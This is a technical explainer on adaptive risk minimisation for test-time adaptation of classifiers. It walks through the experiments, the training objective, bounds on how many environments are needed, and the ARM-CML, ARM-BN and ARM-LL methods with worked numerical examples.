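In the Amazon reviews experiment, unlabelled inputs did provide the information about the environment. Zhu and colleagues trained on 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people and tested on 100,050 reviews by 1,334 others. Using 20 unrated reviews raised average accuracy by 1.2 points. It also raised accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, for whom the model is less accurate than for about nine in ten others, from 55.1% to 56.4%.

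This second gain is also not much larger than the reported uncertainty, which is 0.8 points for both figures. But the authors tried simpler classifiers on fixed text features too, with the average of each person's reviews as the context, and average accuracy improved by 0.2 to 1.1 points in all four comparisons. The effect is therefore probably real but small, perhaps because people's rating standards differ little or because their writing reveals little about those standards. Giving a model each reviewer's identity and testing it on further reviews by the same people would help distinguish these explanations.

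The gain was far larger on a data set in which annotators disagreed about the sentiment of sentences. In the training set, 1,481 annotators gave 59,235 ratings on a five-point scale. A language model that received only the sentence was right 49.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 90.5% when the model also received a dozen demographic details about the annotator, such as age, income, education and politics.

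This shows how useful information about an environment can be, but it is not evidence for ARM, because the model received no unlabelled context. Unlabelled sentences would probably help much less. Unlike Amazon reviewers, who write their own text, annotators rate sentences that someone else wrote, so the sentences contain no information about the annotator unless the choice of sentences depends on who is rating them.

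The annotators were not new to the model either. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the data as having the same annotators in the training and test sets. A profile with a dozen details may be enough to identify one person, so the model may have learned individuals' habits instead of a general relation between demographics and ratings. Zhu and colleagues found that adding the profile improved a linear classifier on fixed text features by less than one point, but improved small neural networks by 23 to 30 points. The profile therefore seems to help mainly through complex combinations of details, which fits either explanation.

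Deng and colleagues did test new annotators, but with representations that a model learns for each annotator instead of demographic profiles. On the same sentiment data, a model given only the text was right 43.9% of the time. Adding the learned representations reduced this to between 37.0% and 40.8%. Profiles might transfer better, since they describe a new person from the start, but the experiment behind the 90.5% result did not test this.

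### Checking a problem before choosing ARM

Müller and colleagues check their criteria by training five models on data from the labelled environments.

| Model | Receives | Predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Input | Label |
| Environment oracle | Input and true environment | Label |
| Baseline environment model | Input | Environment |
| Contextual environment model | Input and context | Environment |
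| Context-aware model | Input and context | Label |

For each criterion, they compare a model that has the extra information with one that does not, and divide the improvement by the score of the less informed model. A practitioner does not need to train all five at once:

1. Train the baseline environment model and test it on new examples from the training environments. If a single input nearly always identifies the environment, as in PACS, a context has little to add.
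2. Train the baseline and the environment oracle. If the true environment does not improve predictions of the label, as in OfficeHome, an estimate of the environment from unlabelled inputs is unlikely to do so.
3. Train the contextual environment model with increasing context sizes. If it never improves on the baseline environment model, unlabelled inputs are the wrong source of information, though a description of the environment might still work.
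4. If the problem passes these tests, train the context-aware model and compare it with the baseline, leaving out one environment at a time. This step is necessary because a problem can meet both necessary conditions and still gain nothing from context.

The results on the four data sets fit this procedure:

| Data set | Environment identified from one input | With context (K) | Does the true environment help? | Does context help? |
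|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson's paradox | 85.5–90.8% | 100% (32) | Yes | Yes |
| Generated shapes | 43.8–50.0% | 98.0–99.6% (128) | Yes | Yes |
| PACS | 99.7% | 100% (4) | No | No |
| OfficeHome | 86.2% | 98.5% (4) | No | No |

Müller and colleagues choose K so that the contextual model identifies the environment almost perfectly. This is reasonable for a handful of environments but not for thousands of users. Suppose the two-writer example has 50 writers of each type. A long context reveals the writer's type but not which individual it is, so the model identifies the writer only 2% of the time, compared with 1.5% from a single character. Yet knowing the type is enough to predict every label correctly. With many similar environments, a practitioner should therefore check whether the contextual model identifies the environment better than the single-input model does, even if its accuracy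 remains low.

The check can also mislead if the models are poor. A network that is too small, or has too little data, may fail to use informative context. Context may also appear informative only because the baseline is too simple, as with the single threshold in the linear example. Repeating the comparison with a larger baseline helps to expose this second problem. Accuracy can also miss a change in the labelling rule that alters the probabilities of the labels but not which label is most likely. Cross-entropy can detect such a change because it is a loss that scores the probabilities themselves.

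## How is the model trained on many environments?

ARM trains the model by having it adapt to known environments in the same way it will adapt to new ones after release. Each training step improves both the classifier and the way it adapts.

### The objective

Zhang and colleagues divide the adaptive model into two parts. The *prediction model*, g(x; θ), is an ordinary classifier that takes one input x. Its parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The *adaptation model*, h, takes θ and a batch of K unlabelled inputs and returns adapted parameters:

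θ' = h(θ, x1, ..., xK; φ).

The parameters of h are φ. The classifier g uses θ' instead of θ to label every input in the batch. The three original methods differ in h: ARM-CML summarises the batch with a context network, ARM-BN recomputes normalisation statistics inside g, and ARM-LL takes a gradient step on a learned loss.

The ARM objective is to find the θ and φ that minimise

E_z [ E_(x, y)|z [ (1/K) Σ_k ℓ( g(x_k; θ'), y_k ) ] ].

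E_z averages over the training environments, numbered z = 1 to S, and E_(x, y)|z averages over batches of K labelled examples from environment z. The loss ℓ measures how far the prediction for x_k is from the true label y_k, and the sum averages it over the batch. This objective approximates the adaptive risk of Blanchard and colleagues by replacing the whole population of environments with the training environments, and p(x) with a batch of K inputs.

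The loss depends only on predictions made after adaptation, so a classifier that does badly with its original θ is acceptable if h reliably turns θ into better parameters.

ARM also gives every environment equal weight, however many examples it has. This matters on Rotated MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each environment is a rotation, from 0 to 130 degrees in steps of 10. The training set has 7,560 images at 0 degrees but only 108 at 130 degrees. The 130-degree images make up 0.3% of the data in pooled training but one fourteenth, or 7%, in ARM training, where each of them appears 70 times as often as a 0-degree image.

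### The algorithm, line by line

Algorithm 1 in the NeurIPS paper minimises this objective by gradient descent. Its first six lines are the training procedure:

1. Set initial values for θ and φ.
2. Repeat the following lines for T training steps.
3. Pick a training environment z, giving each the same probability.
4. Draw K labelled examples (x1, y1), ..., (xK, yK) from z.
5. Compute θ' = h(θ, x1, ..., xK; φ) from the inputs alone.
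6. Predict each label with g(x_k; θ'), add up the losses, and change θ and φ slightly in the direction that reduces the total. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the change.

The last two lines apply after release:

7. Compute θ' from a batch of K unlabelled test inputs.
8. Predict each label with g(x_k; θ').

Lines 7 and 8 repeat the adaptation and prediction of lines 5 and 6, without the correction that needs labels.

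Line 6 updates φ using the chain rule. The loss depends on θ', and θ' depends on φ, so the procedure can calculate how a small change in φ would have altered the loss. Training can therefore use the labels to improve how h adapts the model, even though h never receives them. This requires h to be differentiable, meaning that small changes in θ and φ have calculable effects on θ'.

In practice, each step uses several environments, which makes the estimated direction less noisy. On Rotated MNIST, Zhang and colleagues used six batches of 50 images per step, each from a single rotation, and trained for the equivalent of 200 passes through the data. They trained the methods they compared with ARM on the same total number of images, but in ordinary batches of 50. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters grouped by writer, each step used up to 50 characters from each of two writers.

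### Why each batch comes from one environment

The two-writer example shows how single-environment batches lead to adaptation. A batch from a type 1 writer contains gs labelled "2" and some s1s, while a batch from a type 2 writer contains gs labelled "a" and some s2s. If the classifier ignored the batch, any change that made it more likely to read g as "2" would reduce the loss on the first batch and increase it on the second. The loss can fall on both only if θ' differs between them, so training favours an h that responds to the presence of s1 or s2.

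Now suppose that every character in the batch comes from a randomly chosen writer. Two gs in the same batch can have different labels, but the classifier applies the same θ' to both, so it gives them the same label. The surrounding characters come from other writers, so they carry no information about what a particular g means. No choice of h can reduce the error below 25%, the error of a fixed predictor.

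Zhang and colleagues tested this by retraining ARM-CML and ARM-LL on batches from the pooled training data. The table gives worst-case accuracy. CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C contain photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise or fog. Each environment is one type of corruption at one severity.

| Problem | ARM-CML | ARM-CML, pooled batches | ARM-LL | ARM-LL, pooled batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
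| Rotated MNIST | 88.0% | 63.5% | 88.9% | 79.9% |
| FEMNIST | 70.9% | 61.8% | 67.0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.2% | 60.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 29.1% | 26.3% | 25.4% | 21.6% |

Single-environment batches were better in all eight comparisons, although the gap for ARM-LL on CIFAR-10-C is within the reported uncertainty. With pooled batches, ARM-CML scored below ERM's 74.5% on Rotated MNIST. The likely reason is that a network trained on pooled batches always receives a summary of images with mixed rotations, but at test time it receives a summary of 50 images that all have the same rotation.

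The drop of 24.5 points on Rotated MNIST probably overstates the effect of mixing environments. Pooling the data also removes the equal weighting, so the model gets very few examples of the rare rotations. Training a fixed predictor on all rotations equally often raised its worst-case accuracy from 74.5% to 80.3%. The size of the drop also varied between versions of the paper. In the February 2021 preprint, pooled batches reduced ARM-CML from 88.7% to 78.2% and ARM-LL from 87.2% to 82.4%. The code and tuning changed before the final version, where ARM-CML's score was almost the same but its pooled variant's was almost 15 points lower.

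The two corruption problems are a cleaner test because all their training environments are the same size, so weighting them equally makes no difference. The gaps on these problems are between 0.3 and 3.8 points.

*WILDS* (2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark collection of that name, describes ARM as assuming that all inputs in a batch come from the same environment. This also applies after release, so a handwriting service that mixed several customers' characters in one batch would break the assumption even if it had trained the model correctly.

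### Why the same inputs can serve twice

ARM uses the same K inputs to adapt the model and to score it. Few-shot methods adapt on a support set and score on a separate query set, because the learner receives the support set's labels. If the same images appeared in both sets, the learner could copy the labels without learning to recognise anything.

In ARM, h receives no labels, so adapting to a batch gives θ' no information about that batch's labels beyond what the inputs reveal. The model can still memorise its training images over many passes, as any classifier can, but testing on held-out data detects this. Using the same inputs for adaptation and prediction also matches how the model works after release, when it adapts to a page of characters and then labels that page.

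The model does not have to be scored on the same inputs it adapts to. Müller and colleagues score one input and use other inputs from the same environment as context. Blanchard and colleagues define their predictor so that the sample representing p(x) can include the input to classify but does not have to.

However, inputs can reveal the labels if someone used the labels to group them. Researchers who work on worst-group accuracy often build their groups this way. Waterbirds, one of their standard data sets, consists of pictures of landbirds and waterbirds placed on land or water backgrounds. Its usual groups are the four combinations of bird and background, so all the images in a group have the same label.

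These groups are harmless for a fixed predictor, which classifies one image at a time. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, an adaptive model that receives 50 images from one group only has to learn to output the same label for the whole batch. If it could recognise a single bird 70% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority vote over the 50 images would be right more than 99% of the time.

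The resulting accuracy would be meaningless, because sorting the test images into single-label batches requires already knowing the labels. In real use, a batch could contain both kinds of bird, and giving every image the same label would be wrong for one of them.

Environments may still differ in their proportions of labels, as clinics do under prior probability shift. A model can legitimately use that difference as long as someone could assemble the batch without knowing its labels. They could do so for the patients of one clinic or the characters handwritten by one person, but not for a batch containing only waterbirds.

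### How many environments are enough?

The training data must come from many environments, however large the dataset is. The model has to learn how the labelling rule varies with p(x), and each environment provides only one example of a p(x) paired with its labelling rule.

Blanchard and colleagues make this precise for their kernel method. Suppose there are N training environments, drawn independently from the same population as the test environments, with n labelled examples in each. Their Theorem 2 bounds the gap between the average training loss and the adaptive risk, for all predictors up to a given complexity. With Gaussian kernels, it has the form

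gap ≤ A × √( (log N + log(1/δ)) / n ) + B / √N,

with probability at least 1 − δ. A and B depend on the kernels, the loss and the permitted complexity, and B also depends on δ.

The term with n arises because the learner estimates each environment's input distribution from a sample, and this estimate becomes more accurate with more examples per environment. The term B/√N arises because the training environments are a sample of all possible environments. Training on four times as many hospitals would halve this term, but even unlimited data from each hospital would leave it unchanged.

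Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 labelled examples. The table sets A and B to 1 and leaves out δ to show the trade-off.

| Environments (N) | Examples in each (n) | √(log N / n) | 1/√N | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,500 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.86 |

The best division depends on the real values of A and B, and the actual gap can be much smaller than the bound, but both extremes have a clear weakness. Corollary 5 of the same paper shows that the method's risk approaches the lowest possible adaptive risk as N and n grow without limit, provided that N grows faster than log n but no faster than some power of n, and that the penalty on complex predictors shrinks slowly enough.

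The theorem does not cover the neural networks used in ARM, but Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument from meta-learning. Each environment is like a single data point for the adaptation model h, so h may overfit if it is trained on very few environments. With three, it could learn to recognise which one the examples come from and apply a rule stored for that environment, without learning anything that applies to a fourth.

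They chose their test problems accordingly. Rotated MNIST has 14 training environments, the two corruption problems have 56 each, and FEMNIST has 262 writers, with an average of about 240 characters each. The data sets in DomainBed, the benchmark suite compiled by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, have between three and six environments and far more data in each, which makes it hard to compare results on the two sets of problems. Still, ARM-CML clearly beat ERM on DomainBed's version of MNIST with coloured digits, which has only three environments, so there is no fixed minimum number.

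*Adaptive Domain Generalization via Online Disagreement Minimization* (2022) varies the number of training environments for a different test-time method. It compares training on two and three environments while keeping the total number of images about the same. Adaptation still helped with two environments, but less consistently, with smaller gains on three data sets and a larger gain on the fourth. Two and three environments are too few to show what dozens would add.

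### A limit for fixed predictors

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, ask how many environments a learner needs to find one predictor whose error is at most τ in all but a fraction γ of new environments. This is a stricter requirement than a low average error, since an average of 25% could mean perfect predictions in three quarters of environments and none correct in the rest.

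The number of training environments needed depends on the *domain shattering dimension*, d, which is the size of the largest shattered set of environments. Given an error threshold τ and a margin α, a set is shattered if, however one divides it into two parts, some available predictor has an error below τ − α in every environment of one part and above τ in every environment of the other. In such a set, one cannot infer from good performance in some environments how a predictor will perform in the others. If all environments are very similar, d is at most 1 and a single training environment can be enough.

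The number of environments needed is roughly d/γ, up to constants and logarithmic factors. If d = 10 and the model may fail in at most 5% of environments (γ = 0.05), that is on the order of 200. The upper bound comes from a learner that minimises its largest error across the training environments. The nearly matching lower bound requires a slightly stricter error threshold and may require adding a few environments to the family. In practice, d is hard to calculate, so the theory shows what the number depends on but doesn't give its value for a particular network.

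The result applies only to fixed predictors, and it assumes that one predictor has a reasonably low error in every environment. ARM is most useful when no such predictor exists, as in the two-writer example. There, reading g as "2" gives no errors for type 1 writers but a 50% error for type 2, and reading it as "a" does the reverse.

Dwork and colleagues leave open whether a learner that adjusts its predictor to unlabelled test inputs could succeed with fewer than d environments. Adaptation might reduce the number needed because it can remove errors that no fixed predictor avoids, but learning how to adapt may require more environments.

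In a follow-up, *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) analyse separately how many environments and how many labelled examples the learner needs. Suppose the learner has to do about as well as the predictors that have low error in 99% of its training environments, instead of in all of them. Then the total number of labelled examples it needs no longer grows with the number of environments, but the number of environments must still grow with d.

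The same paper considers a learner that also has a small labelled sample from the test environment. In the worst case, the sample does not reduce the number of training examples required until it is large enough to learn from on its own. An unlabelled sample of the same size cannot help more, since a learner can always ignore labels. This result does not rule out ARM, because the worst case includes problems in which p(x) contains no information about the labelling rule.

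### When the environments are unknown

ARM needs environment labels to build its training batches, and some data sets lack them. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) assumes that these labels are unavailable, because clinical data often come without reliable or relevant records of their origin. It therefore trains a fixed predictor on pooled data. An adaptive model would need some substitute for the missing labels.

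In their February 2021 preprint, Zhang and colleagues tried to learn the groups on Rotated MNIST with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each image into a short code and a decoder reconstructs the image from it. The code was one of 12 categories, deliberately fewer than the 14 rotations. The decoder also received the digit's label, so the category could record variation other than which digit the image showed. Images generated from the different categories showed that the categories had mostly captured rotation. They then treated each category as an environment and trained ARM-CML as usual.

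| Method | Uses true rotations | Worst-case accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 74.3% | 93.6% |
| ARM-CML, pooled batches | No | 78.2% | 94.2% |
| ARM-CML, learned groups | No | 81.7% | 95.2% |
| ARM-CML, true groups | Yes | 88.7% | 96.7% |

The learned groups improved worst-case accuracy about half as much as the true groups did. This is encouraging, but rotation is an unusually easy case because it is the most obvious difference between two images of the same digit. Given photographs from several hospitals, an autoencoder might group them by body size instead of by scanner.

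Defining good training environments is a partly circular problem. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) describes it for methods that try to ignore misleading correlations. A developer needs good environments to find out which correlations are misleading, but needs to know which are misleading to define good environments. ARM has a version of this problem, because the useful groups are those with different labelling rules, and nobody knows the rules in advance.

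Their solution is to create environments by transforming the training data, for example by rotating images, and to learn which transformations to use. They report better worst-case accuracy on standard benchmarks, but for fixed predictors trained with methods such as invariant risk minimisation, rather than for adaptive models. Transformed data could also help an adaptive model handle changes in how inputs look. Such data is less likely to help with product reviews, because no obvious transformation of the text would reproduce another reviewer's standards.

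*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) assigns each trajectory, a record of how a physical system changes over time, to an environment. Neither the environment labels nor the number of environments is given in advance. The method chooses the assignments together with the model's parameters to minimise the overall loss.

Copying this approach in ARM would be risky for classification. If the assignments can depend on the labels, the easiest way to minimise the loss is to group examples by label, and the model can then infer the label from the group, as it would on Waterbirds. The autoencoder avoids this problem because it chooses groups that help to reconstruct the images, and its decoder already has the label.

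A developer may also be able to get environment labels from other data. *DOME* (2026) learns a representation of environments from images with known environments, discarding their class labels, and uses this representation to adapt pretrained classifiers at test time. It trains on 25 environments, 15 of them artificial corruptions and the rest artistic styles and other variations, and holds out 16 for testing. A developer can also train on contexts that mix environments, without grouping examples by environment, as Gupta and colleagues do in one version of their transformer method, in-context risk minimisation (ICRM).

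## How does the context change the network's predictions?

The three original ARM methods adapt different parts of the classifier. ARM-CML gives it an extra input, ARM-BN rescales the signals inside it, and ARM-LL changes its weights, the learned numbers that determine how each layer transforms the previous layer's output.

### ARM-CML: a description of the batch

ARM-CML (for "contextual meta-learning") uses two networks. The *context network*, f_cont, has the parameters φ and turns each input x_k into a vector. The average of these vectors is a summary of the batch:

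c = (1/K) Σ_k f_cont(x_k; φ).

The *prediction network*, f_pred, then uses the pair (x_k, c) to label each input x_k. Its weights are the same in every environment, and only c differs. In the notation of the ARM objective, θ' is θ together with c.

In the two-writer example, the context network could output (1, 0) for s1, (0, 1) for s2 and (0, 0) for the ambiguous g. A type 1 writer's batch of g, g, s1, g, s1 then has the summary (0.4, 0). The prediction network can classify g as "2" when the first number in the summary is positive and as "a" when the second is. Training adjusts the context network towards outputs that make the predictions more accurate, so nobody has to design them.

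An image is a grid of pixels with one or more *channels*, such as red, green and blue. Zhang and colleagues give the summary the same height and width as the image so they can stack it on the image as extra channels. A greyscale image from Rotated MNIST gains 12 channels, and one from FEMNIST gains one. Their context network for these data sets has three convolutional layers with 5×5 filters, so each number in the summary is computed from a 13×13-pixel patch at one position and averaged over the batch. The summary can therefore show where ink tends to fall in an environment's images.

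To keep the comparison with other methods fair, ARM-CML's prediction network has two convolutional layers instead of four. Based on the layer sizes listed in the paper, ARM-CML has about 570,000 convolution weights on Rotated MNIST and the ERM network has 1.2 million, so ARM-CML's higher accuracy there doesn't come from a larger network.

ARM-CML can also handle inputs that arrive one at a time. After t inputs, the model has a summary c_t, and a new input x changes it to

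c_(t+1) = t/(t+1) × c_t + 1/(t+1) × f_cont(x; φ).

In the example above, the summary after the first four characters is (0.25, 0). The fifth character is an s1, so the first number becomes 4/5 × 0.25 + 1/5 × 1 = 0.4, the same as in the batch calculation. The model needs to store only c and t, so a handwriting service could discard each character after reading it. The first predictions are the least informed, since the first character has only itself as context.

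### What an average can carry

An average ignores the order of the inputs, which is appropriate if they are drawn independently from one environment. It can keep much of the other information in the batch. For example, if every possible shape had its own coordinate, as s1 and s2 do above, the average would be the share of each shape in the batch, which is the best available estimate of p(x).

The context network has to compress real images because they are so varied. It encodes each image without access to the rest of the batch or to the image that the model is about to classify. On FEMNIST, which has 62 classes, a single summary of a writer's characters must help the model distinguish "2" from "a" and "l" from "I", although only a few of those characters are relevant to each distinction.

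Researchers met this problem earlier in neural processes, the family of models that inspired ARM-CML. Neural processes predict from a set of labelled examples. *Attentive Neural Processes* (2019) attributes their poor fit to averaging, which gives every example the same weight and makes it hard to learn which ones matter for a given prediction. *Characterizing the Representational Capacity of Neural Processes* (2026) formally describes the same restriction, that examples can affect the prediction only through their averaged encoding. Attention relaxes this restriction by letting the model weight examples differently for each prediction.

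An average also doesn't show the size of the batch. One s1 among two characters gives the summary (0.5, 0), and so do 25 among 50. This is harmless in the two-writer example, where a single s1 is enough to identify the writer. If a shape were only weak evidence of the writer's habits, the model should be more cautious after two characters than after 50, but it can't infer the batch size from c alone.

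### ARM-BN: new statistics inside the network

The numbers that a network's layers compute on the way to a prediction are its *activations*. In an image network, each layer has many channels, and each channel responds to one kind of pattern, such as a vertical edge, at every position in the image. *Batch normalisation* puts the activations of each channel on a common scale. For a batch of K images with H × W positions each, it computes the mean μ and variance σ² of the channel's K × H × W activations, and replaces each activation a with

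γ × (a − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β, which scale and shift the normalised values.

*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the technique to speed up training. With it, an image classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer steps. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch. Afterwards, Ioffe and Szegedy fix them at values estimated from the training data so that each prediction depends only on its own input.

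ARM-BN changes this procedure by building each training batch from a single environment and, after release, computing μ and σ² from the test batch instead of using the fixed values. It has no context network, so φ is empty. Zhang and colleagues note that implementing it takes a one-line code change in a library such as PyTorch.

Suppose γ = 1, β = 0 and ε is ignored, and a channel has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in one environment. A raw activation of 6 becomes (6 − 4)/2 = +1. In another environment, where the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is still 2, the same activation becomes (6 − 8)/2 = −1. Many networks then apply a function that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so the later layers would treat the pattern as present in the first environment and absent in the second. In a batch that mixed the two environments equally, the mean would be 6, and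 the activation would become 0 whichever environment it came from.

The statistics can even change an input's representation in a channel that does not respond to it. Suppose a channel outputs 1 for s1 and 0 for every other shape. In a large batch from a type 1 writer, half the characters are s1s, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and a g becomes (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. In a batch from a type 2 writer, every activation is 0, so a g stays 0. Later layers can learn to classify a g as "2" when this channel is −1 and as "a" when it is 0. With fixed statistics, a g would have the same value in this channel for every writer.

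When inputs arrive one at a time, ARM-BN keeps a running mean of the activations and of their squares, and computes the variance as the mean square minus the square of the mean. After K inputs, these statistics exactly match those of a batch of K only in the first normalised layer, though Zhang and colleagues write that the two are the same. Activations in later layers depend on how earlier layers normalised the input, and the model processed the first inputs with statistics from very little data. To match the batch result, it would have to store those inputs and run them again.

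### Batch normalisation without ARM training

A developer can recompute the statistics in a conventionally trained network too. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) did this for each test batch in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*. In their explanation, a corrupted image can push activations outside the range that the later layers encountered in training, and renormalising brings them back. An earlier version, AdaBN, computes the statistics from the whole test set.

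Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blend the old and new statistics. For a batch of K test images, their mean is

μ = M/(M + K) × μ_train + K/(M + K) × μ_test,

and they combine the variances in the same way. M acts like a number of extra images with training statistics. If M = K = 16, μ_train = 4 and μ_test = 8, the blended mean is 6. With M = 0 the model relies entirely on the test batch, and with a very large M it hardly adapts. They recommend an M between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images, whose own statistics are noisy.

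This plain version differs from ARM-BN only in its training. Its training batches mixed environments, so its later layers never learned to use the differences that remain after normalising examples from a single environment.

### When normalising removes too much

Normalisation cancels some differences between environments. If every activation in a channel rises by the same amount, the mean rises by that amount too, and the normalised values do not change. They also stay the same, apart from the effect of ε, if every activation doubles, because the mean and standard deviation double too.

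An even haze lowers a photograph's contrast and adds a constant brightness. Removing it through normalisation helps a model recognise a pedestrian. But if the task is to estimate air pollution from street photographs, with each city as an environment, normalisation would remove the difference in average haze between cities, which is much of what the model has to measure. ARM training can't restore this difference once the first normalised layer has cancelled it. ARM-CML can preserve it, provided its own networks use fixed statistics.

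A change in the proportions of the classes causes a related problem. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, give an example with two equally common classes. One class has activations centred on −2 and the other on +2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier separates them at 0 and is wrong about 2% of the time. In a new environment, seven eighths of the inputs belong to the lower class, so the mean activation falls from 0 to −1.5. Shifting the mean back to 0 moves the lower class from −2 to −0.5, much closer to the boundary. The error rate rises to about 27%, whereas without the shift it would have stayed at about 2%.

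The same effect occurs in a real network with 37 normalised layers. When the test images all came from one class, recomputing every layer's statistics reduced accuracy to below 50%. Leaving the last 16 layers' statistics unchanged kept accuracy high. Early layers mostly respond to edges and colours, which occur in every class. Later layers respond to features of particular classes, so their means depend on which classes are in the batch.

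The statistics also pool values from all positions in the image. When Burns and Steinhardt blacked out the outer part of each CIFAR-10 image, leaving a quarter of its area visible, the black border distorted the mean for the centre as well. Accuracy was 65.0% with the original statistics and 52.5% with new ones.

These experiments used conventionally trained networks. ARM-BN could do better if class proportions or borders varied across its training environments, since its later layers could learn to adjust for this variation. The s1 channel is an example of how this is possible, because its normalised values still depend on how common s1 is.

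### ARM-LL: one step on a learned loss

ARM-LL ("learned loss") adapts a classifier by gradient descent, as in ordinary training. It replaces the usual loss, which requires labels, with a learned loss that needs only the classifier's outputs.

The classifier g gives each input a score for every class. A small *loss network*, f_loss, with parameters φ, turns the scores for one input into a single number. For a batch of K inputs this produces

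v = [ f_loss(g(x_1; θ); φ), ..., f_loss(g(x_K; θ); φ) ].

The learned loss is the length of this vector, ‖v‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Zhang and colleagues chose the length because it cannot fall below zero. The adapted weights are

θ' = θ − α ∇_θ ‖v‖,

where the gradient ∇_θ ‖v‖ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. They use a step size α of 0.1 and take a single step, both in training and after release. The method follows earlier work by Yu and colleagues (2018) on robots that learn by imitating people.

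At the start of training, φ is random and the step is no use. The label loss, or *outer loss*, corrects this because it scores the predictions made with θ'. As in the general algorithm, the chain rule carries the correction back to φ:

dℓ/dφ = dℓ/dθ' × dθ'/dφ, with dθ'/dφ = −α × d(∇_θ ‖v‖)/dφ.

Suppose the classifier has a single weight, θ = 1, and the best value in one environment is 0.8. If the gradient of the learned loss is 1 and the step size is 0.1, the adapted weight is 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9, which is still too high. Training uses the labels to measure the resulting error and changes φ to make the gradient on such batches larger. A gradient of 2 would give 0.8. In another environment, the best value might be 1.2, which needs a gradient of −2. A learned loss with the same gradient for every batch would miss the best value in at least one of these environments, so training favours a loss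 whose gradient depends on the batch. Training also adjusts θ to a starting point from which one step can reach good weights for many environments.

The loss network receives only class scores, one input at a time, but the gradient step can still depend on other properties of the inputs. This is because two images with identical scores may activate different parts of the classifier, and the gradient then changes different weights.

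Tent, the test-time method that makes predictions more confident, is similar but uses a fixed loss. ARM-LL uses labels from the training environments to learn a loss that improves accuracy, though this loss is not guaranteed to do so in a very different environment.

### Choosing between the three

| | ARM-CML | ARM-BN | ARM-LL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra parameters | Context network | None | Loss network |
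| What adapts | An extra input, c | Means and variances in normalised layers | All the classifier's weights |
| Do the learned weights change? | No | No | Yes |
| Work for each test batch | A pass through each network | One pass through the classifier | A forward pass, a backward pass and a second forward pass |
| Architecture needed | A classifier that accepts c | Batch normalisation layers | A classifier trainable by gradient descent |
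| Inputs one at a time | Running average | Running mean and variance | Possible with smaller steps, but untested |

The methods also differ in how much storage they need to keep an adapted model for each user. On Rotated MNIST, the layer sizes imply that ARM-CML would store 9,408 numbers per environment and ARM-BN would store 1,024. ARM-LL would have to either store a separate copy of more than 1.2 million weights or repeat the gradient step each time the user returns.

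ARM-BN is the easiest to try on a network that already has batch normalisation. ARM-CML is a better choice if the overall level of a signal matters, as in the pollution example. ARM-LL can alter any part of the classifier, but it takes the most computation to run, and training has to differentiate through a gradient step.

Developers can also combine the methods. In the final experiments on corrupted photographs, Zhang and colleagues also recomputed the normalisation statistics in ARM-CML, because they found that this generally helped with corruptions. ARM-CML's results on those two data sets therefore do not isolate the effect of the context network.

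### Other ways to summarise an environment

ARM-CML is one of several methods that reduce an environment to a single vector. They differ in how they learn the vector and where they feed it into the classifier.

Kumagai and Iwata (2018), in *Zero-shot Domain Adaptation without Domain Semantic Descriptors*, also average an encoding of each unlabelled input, but they use the average to compute a mean and a variance for a *latent domain vector*, z. The vector is uncertain, so the model draws several values from the resulting normal distribution and averages the predictions. Each z enters at the last layer, where it determines the classifier's weights. The score for class y is

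h(x) · g_y(z),

the inner product of the input's features, h(x), and the weights that a second network generates for that class. Training rewards accurate labels but penalises distributions of z that stray far from a standard normal distribution.

Unlike ARM-CML, this partly accounts for uncertainty. The variance is a function of an average, so repeating every input ten times would not change it. It can reflect how ambiguous the inputs are but not how many there are. When Zhang and colleagues gave ARM-CML a probabilistic summary of this kind, worst-case accuracy fell by about six percentage points on both Rotated MNIST and FEMNIST. They suggest that the penalty competes with predictive accuracy. Their variant did not generate the classifier's weights from z, so it was not a full test of the older method.

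In *Adaptive Methods for Real-World Domain Generalization*, Dubey, Ramanathan and colleagues (2021) learn the summary separately from the classifier. They first train a network to tell the training environments apart, without using class labels. It learns to map each input to a vector close to the average for its own environment and far from the averages for others. They then freeze this network and train a classifier by ordinary ERM. The classifier extracts features from each image, appends the average vector of the image's environment, and predicts the label from both. Because every example already comes with its environment's vector, this second stage doesn't need single-environment batches.

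The drawback is that a vector identifying the environment may not describe what matters for the label. Two writers with the same habits but different pens should have similar summaries when the task is to read their handwriting, but the first stage is trained to separate them. ARM-CML trains the context network directly on the label loss, so training favours recording information about the pen only if it improves the predictions.

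*Contextual Vision Transformers for Robust Representation Learning* (Bao and Karaletsos, 2023) applies the idea to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them as a sequence of vectors called tokens. The paper's model, ContextViT, averages the patch vectors of all images in the batch from the same environment, applies a learned linear transformation, and adds the result to each image's sequence as one *context token*. Gradients are blocked from flowing through the average so that the patch vectors do not have to serve two purposes.

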